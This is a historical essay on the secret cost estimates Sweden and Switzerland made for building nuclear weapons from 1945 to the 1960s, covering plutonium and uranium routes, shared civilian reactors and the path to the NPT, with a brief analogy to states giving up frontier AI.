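# Sweden's and Switzerland's internal cost studies before abandoning nuclear weapons

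## Two neutral states that studied the bomb and gave it up

Sweden and Switzerland both considered building nuclear weapons after the Second World War and decided against it. They were neutral and belonged to no military alliance, but they had good physicists and capable industries. Between 1945 and the late 1960s, officials in each country studied, mostly in secret, what a bomb would cost, whether their own engineers could make one and how useful it would be in a war. Sweden got much further. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that by 1968 Sweden could have had weapons a few years after deciding to build them. The Swiss effort remained theoretical, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb*.

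Each state completed its renunciation, meaning a binding decision not to build a weapon it could build, by joining the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Neither government negotiated a payment for its promise. The two cases therefore offer some evidence of how much a powerful technology is worth to a state that could have it and gives it up. The same question arises when anyone asks a state to forgo frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models of their time and the computing capacity needed to train them.

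### Why a neutral state would want to know

No treaty obliges anyone to defend a neutral state, so its officers have to plan on fighting alone and consider, for each new weapon, whether an invader will have it and whether their own army can do without it. The Swiss and Swedish militaries began asking about the atomic bomb within two weeks of the United States bombing Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 15 August a Swiss colonel, Hans Frick, wrote to Karl Kobelt, the minister responsible for the army, and urged him to have the weapon's use in Swiss defence studied at once, according to Cerutti's *Neutralité et sécurité*, which draws on Swiss diplomatic papers. Two days later the representative of Sweden's Supreme Commander, the head of its armed forces, asked military researchers to report what was known about the bomb.

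The case for a bomb grew stronger in the 1950s, when lighter weapons appeared. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against military forces on or near the battlefield rather than distant cities, looked useful to an army defending against invasion. Nils Swedlund, the Swedish Supreme Commander, argued this publicly in 1954 and added that such weapons could also deter an attack. NATO had written tactical weapons into its plans, and Swiss officers began to call for their own. In 1957 a secret Swiss commission warned that without nuclear arms the country would be a "military vacuum" in the heart of Europe and would invite an attack from the east. The commission's lawyer, Rudolf Bindschedler, argued that a neutral state had a duty to acquire nuclear arms if nothing else could defend its territory.

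Others drew the opposite conclusion from neutrality. Friedrich Wahlen, then a member of the upper house of the Swiss parliament, said in 1946 that every atomic bomb on Swiss soil would attract a surprise attack. By 1961 he was a government minister, and opponents of the bomb were quoting this remark. He replied that he stood by it for the conditions of 1946, but that small tactical weapons had changed the problem and the country should not restrict its options.

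### Who did the work

In Sweden most of the work fell to the National Defence Research Institute (FOA), which opened in April 1945 and from which the Supreme Commander could order research. Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, counts 27 researchers in its physics department and another 27 outside it working on nuclear weapons by the summer of 1946. By then FOA's head of chemistry, Gustaf Ljunggren, had suggested the approach that shaped later work. He proposed that Sweden develop civilian nuclear energy first and obtain bomb material as a by-product, reversing the American order.

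The state set up a company, AB Atomenergi, for the civilian half of the work in 1947. It developed reactors and later supplied FOA with reactor cost estimates. The company and FOA signed an agreement in December 1949 to share results, and the company undertook to put its resources at FOA's disposal in a serious military situation. The arrangement made sense in a country with so few reactor specialists, but it complicates any estimate of a bomb's cost, which depends on how much of a reactor's cost is assigned to electricity production.

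Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, had studied physics at university and discussed nuclear research with leading scientists. He favoured a Swedish bomb at first. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019), he had doubts by 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister that nuclear weapons would leave Sweden more vulnerable. His party was divided, and from 1958 to 1968 the government postponed the decision while keeping the ability to build a bomb, a policy known as "freedom of action".

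The Swiss minister Kobelt called a conference on 5 November 1945 that founded the Study Commission on Atomic Energy, headed by the Zurich physicist Paul Scherrer. Three months later, in the confidential guidelines *Richtlinien für die Arbeiten der SKA auf militärischem Gebiet*, Kobelt told its members to find out where the world's uranium lay and what foreign weapons plants could produce, and to "strive to develop a Swiss bomb". In public he maintained that Switzerland had no plans for nuclear arms. Stussi-Lauterburg (1996), in *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament*, drily describes this as a rather free reading of the minister's own secret instructions, and adds that a franker statement would have brought irresistible foreign pressure.

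From the mid-1950s the initiative passed to the General Staff, the army's planning body, and to the Military Department, the ministry above it, which Paul Chaudet ran from 1955 to 1966. Both answered to the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, which usually restrained the officers when they pressed for nuclear weapons. In March 1960, a month after France's first nuclear test, the Chief of the General Staff, Jakob Annasohn, wanted to ask the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union whether they would sell Switzerland nuclear weapons. Max Petitpierre, the foreign minister, answered that the country would expose itself to ridicule. He wrote that all three powers would probably refuse or, worse, that the Soviet Union alone might agree in order to cause embarrassment. The Council rejected the plan and barred anyone from approaching a foreign government on the subject without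 its consent.

The two efforts differed greatly in scale. Sweden's FOA had laboratories, a long series of studies and, by the 1960s, a little plutonium to experiment with. The main Swiss estimate comes from the MAP report, a secret 58-page study of November 1963 on the possibilities of making nuclear weapons in Switzerland. Three physicists produced it in about seven months, as volunteers on top of their normal jobs, so its figures deserve more caution.

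### Two routes to the material

A nuclear weapon needs a material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, in which splitting atoms cause other atoms to split. Uranium straight from the mine cannot do this, so most of the effort in the Swedish and Swiss plans went into obtaining one of two materials that can.

One bomb material is highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is a mixture of two forms, and the form that splits easily, uranium-235, makes up less than one per cent of it. An enrichment plant raises that share. The two forms are chemically almost identical, so the plant must separate them by their tiny difference in weight, repeating a small separation many times, for instance by pushing a uranium gas through porous barriers or spinning it in centrifuges. In the 1950s this required a very large plant.

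The other material is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when the common type of uranium absorbs neutrons, the particles that a chain reaction gives off. The used fuel then goes to a reprocessing plant, where chemists dissolve it and separate out the plutonium. The fuel is intensely radioactive, so this work requires heavy shielding. One Swedish plan called for building the plant in a rock cavern.

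Most reactors need a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons down so that they split more atoms. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that a reactor using it needs enriched fuel. Heavy water, which contains a heavier kind of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so the reactor can run on natural uranium. This mattered to Sweden, which had large deposits of low-grade uranium in its shale but no enrichment plant. Buyers of enriched uranium from the United States had to promise not to use it for weapons. With its own uranium, and heavy water from Norway or a plant at home, Sweden could hope to run reactors free of such conditions. FOA's first study, in 1948, had assumed graphite as the moderator, and the next one, in 1953, switched to heavy water.

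Sweden's planners stuck to plutonium throughout, while the Swiss physicists of 1963 estimated that the uranium route would cost about a third as much. In 1968 Sweden still lacked a reprocessing plant and enough heavy water.

### Direct cost and opportunity cost

Suppose a carpenter takes a year off to build a boat. The direct cost is the money spent on timber, the engine and paint. The opportunity cost is the kitchens the carpenter could have fitted that year and whatever else that money could have bought.

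The direct cost of a bomb is what the programme would spend on plants, materials, staff and testing, plus aircraft or missiles if the estimate includes them. Two estimates can differ widely if only one counts the aircraft. The opportunity cost is what the same money, scientists and aircraft would have provided in other uses. In a small country this may well be the harder cost to bear, because a government can buy more concrete but cannot quickly train more reactor physicists.

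### From the first studies to the treaty

| Years | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | FOA starts work on the atomic bomb | Kobelt sets up the Study Commission |
| 1947–1949 | The state founds AB Atomenergi, which signs an agreement with FOA | The government looks for uranium abroad |
| 1954 | The Supreme Commander calls publicly for nuclear weapons | The government buys ten tonnes of uranium from Belgium |
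| 1957–1958 | FOA completes a fourth study; parliament allows only research into protection | A secret commission recommends nuclear arms; the Federal Council issues its declaration of 11 July 1958 |
| 1962–1963 | A military study group plans for 100 tactical weapons | Voters reject two initiatives against nuclear arms; three physicists write the MAP report |
| 1964–1966 | The government refuses money to prepare for production | A scandal over the cost of Mirage fighters discredits the Military Department |
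| 1968–1970 | Sweden signs the NPT on 19 August 1968 and ratifies it on 9 January 1970 | Switzerland signs on 27 November 1969 |
| 1977 | | Switzerland ratifies on 9 March |

The Swiss declaration of July 1958 was the closest either government came to announcing that it would acquire a bomb. The Federal Council stated that the army needed the most effective weapons to preserve the country's independence and protect its neutrality, and that these included nuclear weapons. It had not yet discussed the commission's report. Cerutti attributes the declaration to domestic politics. A movement against nuclear arms had formed that May, and the justice minister, Markus Feldmann, wanted a firm public answer. Many readers at home and abroad took the text for a decision to buy or build nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Anastas Mikoyan told the Swiss ambassador that it meant the end of Swiss neutrality.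 In August the Council explained that it had only stated a principle and had not made a final decision, but it never withdrew the declaration.

Swiss citizens then voted twice on nuclear weapons. On 1 April 1962 they rejected a constitutional ban on making, importing, storing or using them by 537,138 votes to 286,895. Opponents called the ban premature, since small and "clean" bombs might soon be possible (Bolliger 2010, *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*). Only four cantons accepted it, Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Ticino, none of them German-speaking. On 26 May 1963 voters rejected a milder proposal from the Social Democrats, which would have required a popular vote before the army acquired nuclear weapons, by 451,238 votes to 274,061. This proposal received fewer yes votes than the ban had, on a lower turnout (Bolliger 2010, *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid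 über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*).

These results do not show popular support for a bomb, because neither ballot was on that question. The Swiss Federal Council had stressed before the second vote that the only issue was who should decide, and a 1907 law gave that decision to parliament. Still, the anti-nuclear side's two heavy defeats encouraged the General Staff and made it awkward for the government to give up the nuclear option. Swedish opinion, by contrast, turned against a national bomb. Polls there found 40 per cent for and 36 per cent against in 1957, and 17 per cent for and 69 per cent against in 1965.

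Sweden signed the NPT within weeks of its opening for signature. On 20 August 1968, the Swiss foreign minister, Willy Spühler, proposed that Switzerland sign too, but the next day the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, invaded Czechoslovakia. The government put off signing for more than a year, and opponents in parliament then delayed ratification until 1977. A small official committee, which met 27 times in all, continued until 1988. Its task was to keep Switzerland a threshold state, one that has no nuclear weapon but could make one fairly quickly.

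### How good the records are

Few governments open files of this kind, but Sweden and the United States have declassified some, according to Palgrave, the publisher of a later book by Jonter. The fullest account of the Swedish cost studies is Jonter's 2001 report, which the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate commissioned to show international inspectors that the weapons work had stopped. The Inspectorate therefore had a reason to want a clear finding that the work had ended, but no obvious stake in whether a bomb looked cheap or expensive in 1955. A government inquiry had concluded in 1987 that FOA always kept within the limits politicians set for its research, but Jonter found that it had exceeded them on a few occasions.

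Jonter worked from FOA's archive and from the papers behind the 1987 inquiry, which stayed secret until 1995. The authorities still withheld information that the NPT obliges Sweden to keep from others, as well as some material on national security, but he believed he had seen what he needed to answer his questions.

The Swiss evidence is more uneven. Stussi-Lauterburg, a military historian in government service, drew on open files in the Federal Archives for the early years. For 1965 to 1988 he used internal papers that the Chief of the General Staff had collected on the Swiss president's instructions, some of which were still closed to other researchers when Cerutti wrote in 2012. Readers therefore depend heavily on one official historian for that period. The English translation also has slips. It gives the extra money the government requested for the Mirage fighters as 576 million francs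 in one place and 567 million in another. The 1963 cost estimates are better supported, because Cerutti cites the MAP report itself, page by page, and its totals match those in Stussi-Lauterburg's outline. Scherrer's exact part in the early military work remains unclear because documents are lacking, and some internal Swiss files from after 1969 were still closed as of 2012.

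## What Sweden's studies said a bomb would cost

Between 1948 and 1965, FOA and the Supreme Commander's staff estimated the cost of a Swedish bomb at least six times. Their totals range from 240 million to 2,200 million kronor, mostly because the planners chose to count different things. The lowest figure covered a reactor and plants able to supply one to three weapons a year. The highest covered a programme of a hundred weapons and included interest on loans. Nearly all the figures come from Jonter, who sometimes gives a total without breaking it down.

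### The first estimates, 1948 and 1953

In February 1948 the Chief of the Defence Staff asked FOA how the Swedish forces might use nuclear energy, and how long it would take and how much it would cost to make weapons. Within three months, FOA's researchers replied. They rejected enriched uranium as too complicated and therefore too expensive. Instead they proposed one large reactor, fuelled by natural uranium and moderated by graphite, that would produce about a kilogram of plutonium a day. They thought this was enough for five to ten weapons a year. They estimated the cost at 450 million kronor, excluding the cost of a build-up period of three to four years.

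That is a large omission, because a state normally pays for most of its mines, reactors and factories during the build-up. According to Jonter, FOA had worked from what it knew about bombs and from estimates of the operating costs of producing uranium and plutonium. Elsewhere in the report, he says the 1948 study arrived at 50 million kronor a year. The two figures would agree if the programme ran for nine years, but he does not explain how they are related.

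The timetable was optimistic too. FOA allowed two years to set up the mine and works, five to ten years to produce 500 to 1,000 tonnes of uranium, and one year to make the bombs. That adds up to eight to thirteen years, and FOA's overall estimate was "about eight years, probably longer". It also assumed that it could find the staff and materials and that the reactors would be built as planned, although Sweden had not built even a small one.

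The 1948 study's greatest weakness was its assumption about how much plutonium each weapon needed. FOA assumed 36 to 72 kilograms in 1948 but only 8 to 15 five years later, as Jonter notes in his 2010 article. On the later assumption, the same reactor, at the same price, would have supplied roughly 24 to 45 weapons a year instead of five to ten. A cost per weapon taken from the 1948 study would therefore be of little use.

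Jan Rydberg, who headed FOA's nuclear chemistry section, asked for a new study at the start of 1953. He argued that lighter weapons had become possible and that progress in nuclear energy should have made them cheaper. FOA gave the job to Sigvard Eklund, a physicist who had worked on the 1948 study and had since become head of research at AB Atomenergi. Eklund kept plutonium as the bomb material but chose a heavy-water reactor, because it would need less uranium.

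He also planned on a much smaller scale. The reactor of 1948 would have produced 500 to 1,500 megawatts of heat. Eklund knew of no heavy-water reactor that produced more than 75 megawatts, so he based his plan on reactors of that size. One would make enough plutonium for one to three weapons a year, and would cost 240 million kronor to build and 26 million a year to run. Two would make enough for three to five weapons a year, and would cost 378 million to build and 41 million a year to run. If work began in the financial year 1954/55, the first reactor could be ready by 1960 and the second by 1963. The project would need at least 500 people, a fifth of them with university degrees.

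Eklund's estimate was more useful than the 1948 estimate because it separated construction costs from running costs. It still covered only the cost of supplying weapons. Jonter mentions no aircraft, missiles or test explosions in describing it.

A small group from AB Atomenergi and the Atomic Committee, the government's expert advisers on nuclear energy, reviewed the report in secret and accepted it as a correct summary of what Sweden knew. But Eklund had hoped to import heavy water from Norway, and the reviewers wanted Sweden to make its own because nobody could guarantee the Norwegian supply. They also doubted that plutonium would remain the better material if Sweden wanted more weapons and had more time to build them, and asked for a study of the alternative.

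One of Eklund's inputs, the amount of uranium needed, turned out to be far too low. In May 1953 FOA expected reactors for three to five weapons a year to need 10 to 40 tonnes of uranium at the start and 10 tonnes a year afterwards. By April 1954 it expected them to need 100 to 160 tonnes at the start and 35 to 40 tonnes a year afterwards. Torsten Magnusson, the head of FOA's physics department, gave the new quantities to the defence command that month. They meant higher costs, so the 1953 estimate was out of date within a year of its completion.

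### Plutonium against enriched uranium, 1955

Magnusson finished the next full study in November 1955. He had much better information than Eklund, because the United States had released previously secret data on nuclear energy at a conference in Geneva that summer. FOA now thought that a weapon could weigh as little as 100 kilograms and would need about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

In the study, Magnusson answered the reviewers' question about materials by estimating the cost of supplying three weapons a year. The plutonium route would cost 250 million kronor to build and 30 million a year to run. Enriching uranium by gas diffusion, which uses porous barriers, would cost 275 million to build and 60 million a year to run. Electromagnetic separation, which sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field where the heavier ones follow a wider curve, would cost 1,200 million to build and 200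 million a year to run. It would employ 2,000 people, compared with 600 to 700 for either of the other methods.

The plutonium and gas diffusion routes would have cost nearly the same to build, and plutonium's advantage lay almost entirely in its lower running costs. Over ten years, plutonium would have cost 550 million kronor and gas diffusion 875 million. Construction accounted for only 25 million of the 325 million difference. Plutonium was also cheaper at five weapons a year, at 350 million to build and 45 million a year to run, compared with 410 million and 90 million a year for gas diffusion.

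These figures also show that extra weapons would have been much cheaper once the plants existed. Thirty weapons, built at three a year for ten years, would have cost about 18 million kronor each. Fifty, built at five a year over the same period, would have cost 16 million each. The additional twenty weapons would have cost only 12.5 million each.

With better knowledge, the estimated investment rose from 240 million to 250 million, even though three weapons a year now required about 18 kilograms of plutonium, compared with the 33 that Eklund's single reactor was to make. The larger uranium requirement discovered in 1954 is probably part of the reason.

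Magnusson also argued in favour of plutonium that most of the money would go into plants and experience that the civilian energy programme could use, and that Sweden could burn the plutonium in reactors if it later gave up its weapons. If Sweden was going to build those reactors anyway, the bomb would add less than 250 million kronor to national spending. How much less depended on whether one reactor could serve both the weapons and energy programmes.

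### One reactor for two jobs

In May 1957 the Supreme Commander asked for another study, due in August. This time FOA considered only a plutonium bomb. It calculated that the work would need up to 387 staff, including 246 researchers, and its schedule required half a kilogram of plutonium a week from the middle of 1961. Jonter reports no total price for this study. The 120 million kronor in FOA's 1958 weapons programme was a research budget, not an estimate of the bomb's total cost.

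FOA left the choice of reactor to AB Atomenergi, which wrote eight reports on the question between January 1958 and March 1964. Jonter covers these reports in a separate study of the company. In the first report, AB Atomenergi argued against Magnusson's idea. For technical and economic reasons, it preferred a reactor that made only weapons plutonium.

Weapons and power production conflict over how long fuel should stay in the reactor. Plutonium for weapons must be almost entirely one isotope, and more of an unwanted isotope builds up the longer the fuel stays in. A weapons programme therefore replaces the fuel early, while a power company wants to leave it in as long as possible to get the most energy for its money. Using one reactor for both means making and reprocessing more fuel for the same amount of heat or electricity.

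In 1960 AB Atomenergi calculated that a reactor built to heat homes would, with frequent fuel changes, produce heat at a higher price than ordinary oil-fired heating. It repeated the calculation that November under different conditions and again found that the heat would not be competitive. The reactor for weapons alone had also become more expensive. The company's fourth report put the cost 25 to 30 per cent above its July 1958 estimate, mainly because of the reactor itself.

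In May 1961 a working party under the Supreme Commander drew a different conclusion. Its draft, *Swedish nuclear armaments*, dismissed a reactor built only for weapons as far too expensive. One of the two civilian stations it then considered was Marviken, a large power reactor planned near Norrköping. Marviken would probably run on heavy water that the supplier did not allow to be used for weapons. It would also need its own plant to separate the plutonium, which would make it as expensive as a programme solely for weapons.

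That left Ågesta, a small station then under construction south of Stockholm to heat a suburb. If its operators changed the fuel twice as often as usual, it could yield 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two weapons. At that rate, a stock of a hundred would have taken fifty years. The civilian programme was already paying for the reactor, but Sweden would have had to build a reprocessing plant and replace Ågesta's 26 tonnes of American heavy water with heavy water that came without conditions on its use.

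### A hundred weapons: the Nuclear Device Group of 1962

In June 1961 a new body, the Nuclear Device Group, began preparing material for the Supreme Commander's 1962 defence plan. FOA was closely involved but did not run it. Jonter calls the group's February 1962 report the most thorough study to date. The group judged that the weapons had considerable military value, and it priced a complete force of a hundred tactical weapons and the means to deliver them.

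The group costed three versions:

- 1,115 million kronor, with a reactor built only to make plutonium and with attack aircraft as carriers.
- 1,812 million, with plutonium from Marviken, aluminium-clad fuel and missiles.
- 1,988 million, with plutonium from Marviken, zircaloy-clad fuel and a mixture of aircraft, missiles and submarines.

The cladding, the metal tube around the uranium, determined what else the reactor could do. AB Atomenergi's study of Ågesta found that zircaloy, a zirconium alloy that withstands temperatures of 300 to 350 degrees, suited the reactor better than aluminium but made the fuel and the reprocessing more expensive. ASEA, the electrical company involved in designing Marviken, reported in January 1962 that a guaranteed 70 kilograms of plutonium a year would require aluminium cladding, which would prevent the station from producing electricity at the same time. Under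 the version costing 1,812 million, Marviken therefore probably could not have worked as a power station while it made plutonium. Jonter does not say whether the group counted the lost electricity.

The group changed both the reactor and the carriers between the first two versions, so the gap of 697 million kronor is not simply the cost of using Marviken. The carriers may well explain much of it. The group thought the air force could easily adapt the Lansen, an attack aircraft it already had, whereas a missile force would have needed new missiles. The aircraft manufacturer SAAB was still studying a ground-based system. The choice of carrier also affected the cost of the plutonium, since a smaller weapon needed more of it.

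The group recommended Marviken, even though the cheapest version it studied used the weapons-only reactor. It wanted Sweden to acquire the necessary plants step by step within the civilian programme and make the final decision later. It admitted that this might mean using the civilian programme more than would be economical if weapons were the only aim, so part of the higher cost paid for the option to wait. The group rejected Ågesta because of its high operating costs and small output.

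The group then compared the cost with the defence budget. A programme running from 1965 to 1975 would take 5 per cent of military spending in those years. If it ran from 1964/65 to 1979/80, the share would fall to 2.7 per cent. The group therefore concluded that Sweden could afford the weapons without risking significant cuts in other weapon systems.

The percentages depend on some favourable assumptions. Jonter does not say which of the three totals they refer to. The average defence budget in the shorter programme would be about 4 billion kronor a year if they refer to the largest total, but only 2.2 billion if they refer to the smallest. Spreading the same cost over fifteen years instead of ten would reduce 5 per cent only to about 3.3, so the 2.7 per cent figure requires larger annual budgets in the later years. The group also measured its programme against the budgets the Supreme Commander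 was proposing, which parliament had not approved. Five per cent of the whole defence budget is also a much larger share of the money left for new equipment after staff and running costs.

Cole (1996), by contrast, considers the costs quite prohibitive in *Atomic Bombast*, because Sweden could not pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons at the same time. An average of 5 per cent does not look prohibitive by itself. Cole and the group disagree mainly about how much room there was in the budget. The group assumed that the Supreme Commander would get the money he wanted, while Cole assumed that a Social Democratic government would have had to choose among the three.

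### The calculations of 1963 and 1965

A 1963 calculation put the cost at 2,200 million kronor, about a tenth more than the most expensive version from the year before. Two years later, a memorandum for the Supreme Commander's next defence plan estimated that a programme of a hundred weapons would cost 1,950 million, including carriers, testing and development.

The 1965 memorandum attributed the fall of 250 million mainly to a change in accounting. The 1963 total had included interest and loan repayments, while the new one allowed for depreciation, which spreads the price of a plant over the years it is in use. For example, if the state borrowed 100 million kronor for a plant at 4 per cent interest and repaid it in ten equal yearly instalments, it would pay 22 million in interest. The plant would cost 122 million with interest included and 100 million without it. The 1963 figure was 13 per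 cent higher than the 1965 one, so the difference in method could account for the whole fall.

In the 1965 calculation, the planners assumed a reactor designed only to make plutonium, instead of one that would also generate electricity. They also shortened the time from decision to production from seven years to five and a half, mainly because knowledge of nuclear energy was growing faster.

### What the figures have in common

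The table compares the estimates. For 1953 and 1955, the cost per weapon is the investment plus ten years of running costs, divided by the number of weapons made in those ten years. For the later estimates, it is the total divided by a hundred. The last column converts each sum to today's prices using the rise in Swedish consumer prices. The multipliers are roughly 24 for 1948, 19 for 1953, 18 for 1955, 14 for 1962, 13.5 for 1963 and 12.5 for 1965.

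| Estimate | Weapons | Cost at the time (million kronor) | Carriers counted | Cost per weapon at the time (million kronor) | Cost in today's prices (billion kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948, FOA | 5–10 a year | 450, without build-up | None mentioned | Not meaningful | 11 |
| 1953, Eklund, one reactor | 1–3 a year | 240 + 26 a year | None mentioned | 17–50 | 4.6 + 0.5 a year |
| 1953, Eklund, two reactors | 3–5 a year | 378 + 41 a year | None mentioned | 16–26 | 7.2 + 0.8 a year |
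| 1955, Magnusson, plutonium | 3 a year | 250 + 30 a year | None mentioned | 18 | 4.5 + 0.5 a year |
| 1955, Magnusson, plutonium | 5 a year | 350 + 45 a year | None mentioned | 16 | 6.3 + 0.8 a year |
| 1962, weapons-only reactor | 100 | 1,115 | Aircraft | 11 | 16 |
| 1962, Marviken, aluminium cladding | 100 | 1,812 | Missiles | 18 | 25 |
| 1962, Marviken, zircaloy cladding | 100 | 1,988 | Aircraft, missiles, submarines | 20 | 28 |
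| 1963 | 100 | 2,200, with interest | Probably | 22 | 30 |
| 1965 | 100 | 1,950 | Yes | 20 | 24 |

At ten kronor to the dollar, the Nuclear Device Group's range is 1.6 to 2.8 billion dollars in today's money. Jonter himself converted the figures from the two earliest studies into 2008 US dollars. He puts the 1948 figure of 450 million kronor at 1 billion dollars, Eklund's one-reactor scheme at 400 million dollars plus 43 million a year, and the two-reactor scheme at 632 million dollars plus 51 million a year. The 51 million appears to be an error, since the rate he used for Eklund's other figures would give about 68 million.

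Converting the programme's cost into today's money using consumer prices understates the burden on Sweden. The conversion accounts for changes in what money buys, but Sweden's economy was far smaller in 1962 than it is now, so the same inflation-adjusted sum was a larger share of it. The group's comparison with the defence budget is a better guide to the burden, although its assumptions are generous.

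The costs per weapon are even harder to compare because they cover different things, although nearly all of them fall between 11 and 26 million kronor. Magnusson's study in 1955 and the Nuclear Device Group's missile version in 1962 both put the cost at 18 million. Magnusson's figure, which would have been over 23 million in 1962 prices, covered a weapon but no means of delivering it. The group's figure included a share of a missile force, but was still lower in real terms because it spread the cost of the plants over a hundred weapons instead of thirty.

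The ten-year period is also arbitrary, and a shorter one makes each weapon more expensive. If Magnusson's plants had run for only five years, each of their fifteen weapons would have cost 27 million kronor, about twice the 14 million per weapon for a twenty-year run.

### Who would pay for the shared plants

Several of these totals involved a dispute over who would pay. In October 1960 officials from FOA and AB Atomenergi met to discuss a reprocessing plant for both civilian and military needs, estimated to cost 60 million kronor. Both sides wanted the plant, but each hoped the other would pay for it. Harry Brynielsson, AB Atomenergi's managing director, questioned whether the company should carry the whole cost. Magnusson replied that the defence side was unlikely to pay 60 million either, even if the plant was useful for its research, although FOA might contribute to a pilot project.

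In January 1954 FOA estimated that a separation plant with an output of 65 to 130 kilograms of plutonium would cost less than 23 million kronor. By April 1962 the estimate was 116 million, plus 21 million a year to run the plant. AB Atomenergi planned to build it at Sannäs on the west coast and produce 270 kilograms of plutonium a year. The estimate had grown fivefold in eight years, for a plant with two to four times the output.

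How much of the 116 million belongs to the bomb depends on what Sweden would have built without it. One could charge the bomb with all of it, because weapons need the plant, or with none of it, if the power industry was going to build the same plant anyway. The most defensible answer is the extra cost that the weapons cause. The Nuclear Device Group expected the civilian programme to need reprocessing no earlier than 1975, while weapons ready in 1972 needed it some years before. Building the plant five years early, at 4 per cent interest a year, would have cost the state about 23 million kronor in interest, plus the running costs for those years.

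This reasoning holds only if there is civilian demand for reprocessing, and that demand was disappearing. A European company was building a reprocessing plant at Mol in Belgium, and Sweden had a share in it. The working party of 1961 had already foreseen that this would make it hard to persuade the civilian side to invest in a Swedish plant. As an international market in reprocessing grew, the industry no longer needed one. The weapons programme would then have been the Sannäs plant's only customer, and its budget would have had to cover the full 116 million. That is still only about 6 per cent of a programme of 1,950 million, so the outcome of the dispute over reprocessing could not by itself have made the bomb cheap or expensive.

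Heavy water followed the same pattern. A weapons programme needed heavy water whose use the supplier had no right to inspect. In 1954 FOA found that making it in a Swedish plant would cost about 1.5 million kronor a tonne, while Norway charged 1 million. For the 30 tonnes in Magnusson's smaller scheme, making it in Sweden would have added 15 million to an investment of 250 million. Power stations had no reason to pay this premium, because they could use cheaper American water under inspection. Brynielsson told the meeting in 1960 that there was no civilian need for a Swedish heavy-water plant for the time being, which implied that any plant built then would be for the bomb.

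The reactor was the largest item shared by the civilian and weapons programmes, but their needs diverged here too. By the early 1960s the engineers were leaning towards running Marviken on cheap American enriched uranium, which a weapons programme could not use. AB Atomenergi's eighth report, in March 1964, again found that a reactor built only to produce plutonium was the best choice. A supplement to the Nuclear Device Group's report reached the same conclusion that September. The planners of 1965 therefore included the full cost of a reactor in the cost of the bomb.

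The total for 1965 was lower than the one for 1963 despite this change. The accounting explains part of the drop, and another likely reason is that sharing a reactor had never saved much. A joint reactor moved some of the cost from the defence budget to electricity customers, but the frequent fuel changes raised the combined cost of plutonium and electricity. The joint route could therefore look cheaper to a defence minister even when the country as a whole paid more for it.

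### Delays and rising estimates

Tying the bomb to civilian power also delayed it. In 1955 FOA expected Swedish weapons within eight to ten years, so by 1965 at the latest. In 1958 it planned a prototype for 1966. By 1962 the Nuclear Device Group had moved the first weapon to 1972, blaming the slow progress of the civilian programme. Civilian nuclear power had become less urgent because oil was now cheap and plentiful, and Jonter describes how this allowed Marviken's opening to slip from 1963 to 1968. The group thought it could limit the delay to two or three years if Sweden ordered heavy water free of conditions almost at once.

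None of the studies seems to have estimated the cost of delay separately. Delay raised the totals partly through inflation, since Swedish prices rose by more than a quarter between 1955 and 1962. A longer programme would also have meant paying several hundred specialists for longer before the first weapon was ready.

All ten figures in the table are paper estimates, and Sweden's experience with civilian reactors suggests that they were too low. Vattenfall, the state power company, found that a nuclear heating plant planned for Västerås would cost much more than it had first thought, and the government refused to make up the difference. Marviken fared worse, because its designers had included steam-superheating equipment that they later judged unsafe. Removing it would have taken a couple of years and 40 million kronor, and in May 1970 they abandoned the station, which had never run. AB Atomenergi's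 own estimate for a weapons reactor had risen by 25 to 30 per cent in about two years, although no one had started building it. The same rise would have brought the cost of the whole 1965 programme to about 2,500 million kronor.

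## What Switzerland's studies said a bomb would cost

Switzerland's first estimate of a bomb's cost came in November 1963, fifteen years after FOA's. Three physicists put the cost at 720 million francs if the country enriched uranium and 2,100 million if it made plutonium, or about 850 million and 2,500 million kronor at the official exchange rates of the time. Sweden's 1965 estimate of 1,950 million kronor lies between the two, but unlike the Swiss figures, it included the aircraft or missiles that would carry the weapons.

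### Studies without a price, 1955–1960

Hans Streuli, who as finance minister would have had to find the money for a Swiss bomb, was one of the first ministers to press for one. In December 1955, according to Cerutti, he told the cabinet's military committee that Switzerland's defence would be much stronger if it had its own tactical nuclear weapons. He later advised Chaudet, the minister responsible for the army, to sound out the Swedes, whose research was further along.

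The Military Department expected to depend on civilian industry, much as Ljunggren had proposed in Sweden. In its October 1956 paper, which Dodis published as *Utilisation pacifique de l'énergie atomique*, the department urged the government to build a Swiss nuclear industry as fast as possible. Chaudet explained that the great powers had developed the military uses of nuclear energy first, but that in Switzerland these would depend closely on civilian progress.

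On 29 March 1957 Louis de Montmollin, the Chief of the General Staff, opened the first meeting of the secret commission that later warned of a "military vacuum". Some members could have begun estimating costs, including Otto Zipfel, the government's delegate for atomic energy, and Rudolf Sontheim, who directed Reaktor AG, the company set up to build research reactors. Montmollin forbade the members to discuss the matter with anyone he had not approved. The commission finished its study that autumn. The title referred to the possibilities of making nuclear weapons in Switzerland, but according to Cerutti the study considered only the military and political side. The members agreed unanimously that the army needed the weapons, apparently without working out what they would cost.

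On 23 December 1958, the Federal Council secretly instructed the Military Department to study both buying and making nuclear weapons, and to step up the search for uranium in Switzerland. It also accepted the finance ministry's condition that any money for this work appear as a separate budget item, which would have made it hard to pay for a bomb without parliament noticing.

The Military Department did not act on its instructions in 1959, when it was busy reorganising the army. The plan that the Council rejected in the spring of 1960 included two ways to save on development. Chaudet wanted to offer France a contribution to the cost of its nuclear tests if Swiss experts could take part, and to offer Sweden money for its research. As late as October 1963, the General Staff's head of planning, Eugen Studer, still thought France might sell Switzerland finished weapons. But the Council barred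 officials from asking for a price, so the Swiss figures cover only weapons made at home.

### The MAP report of November 1963

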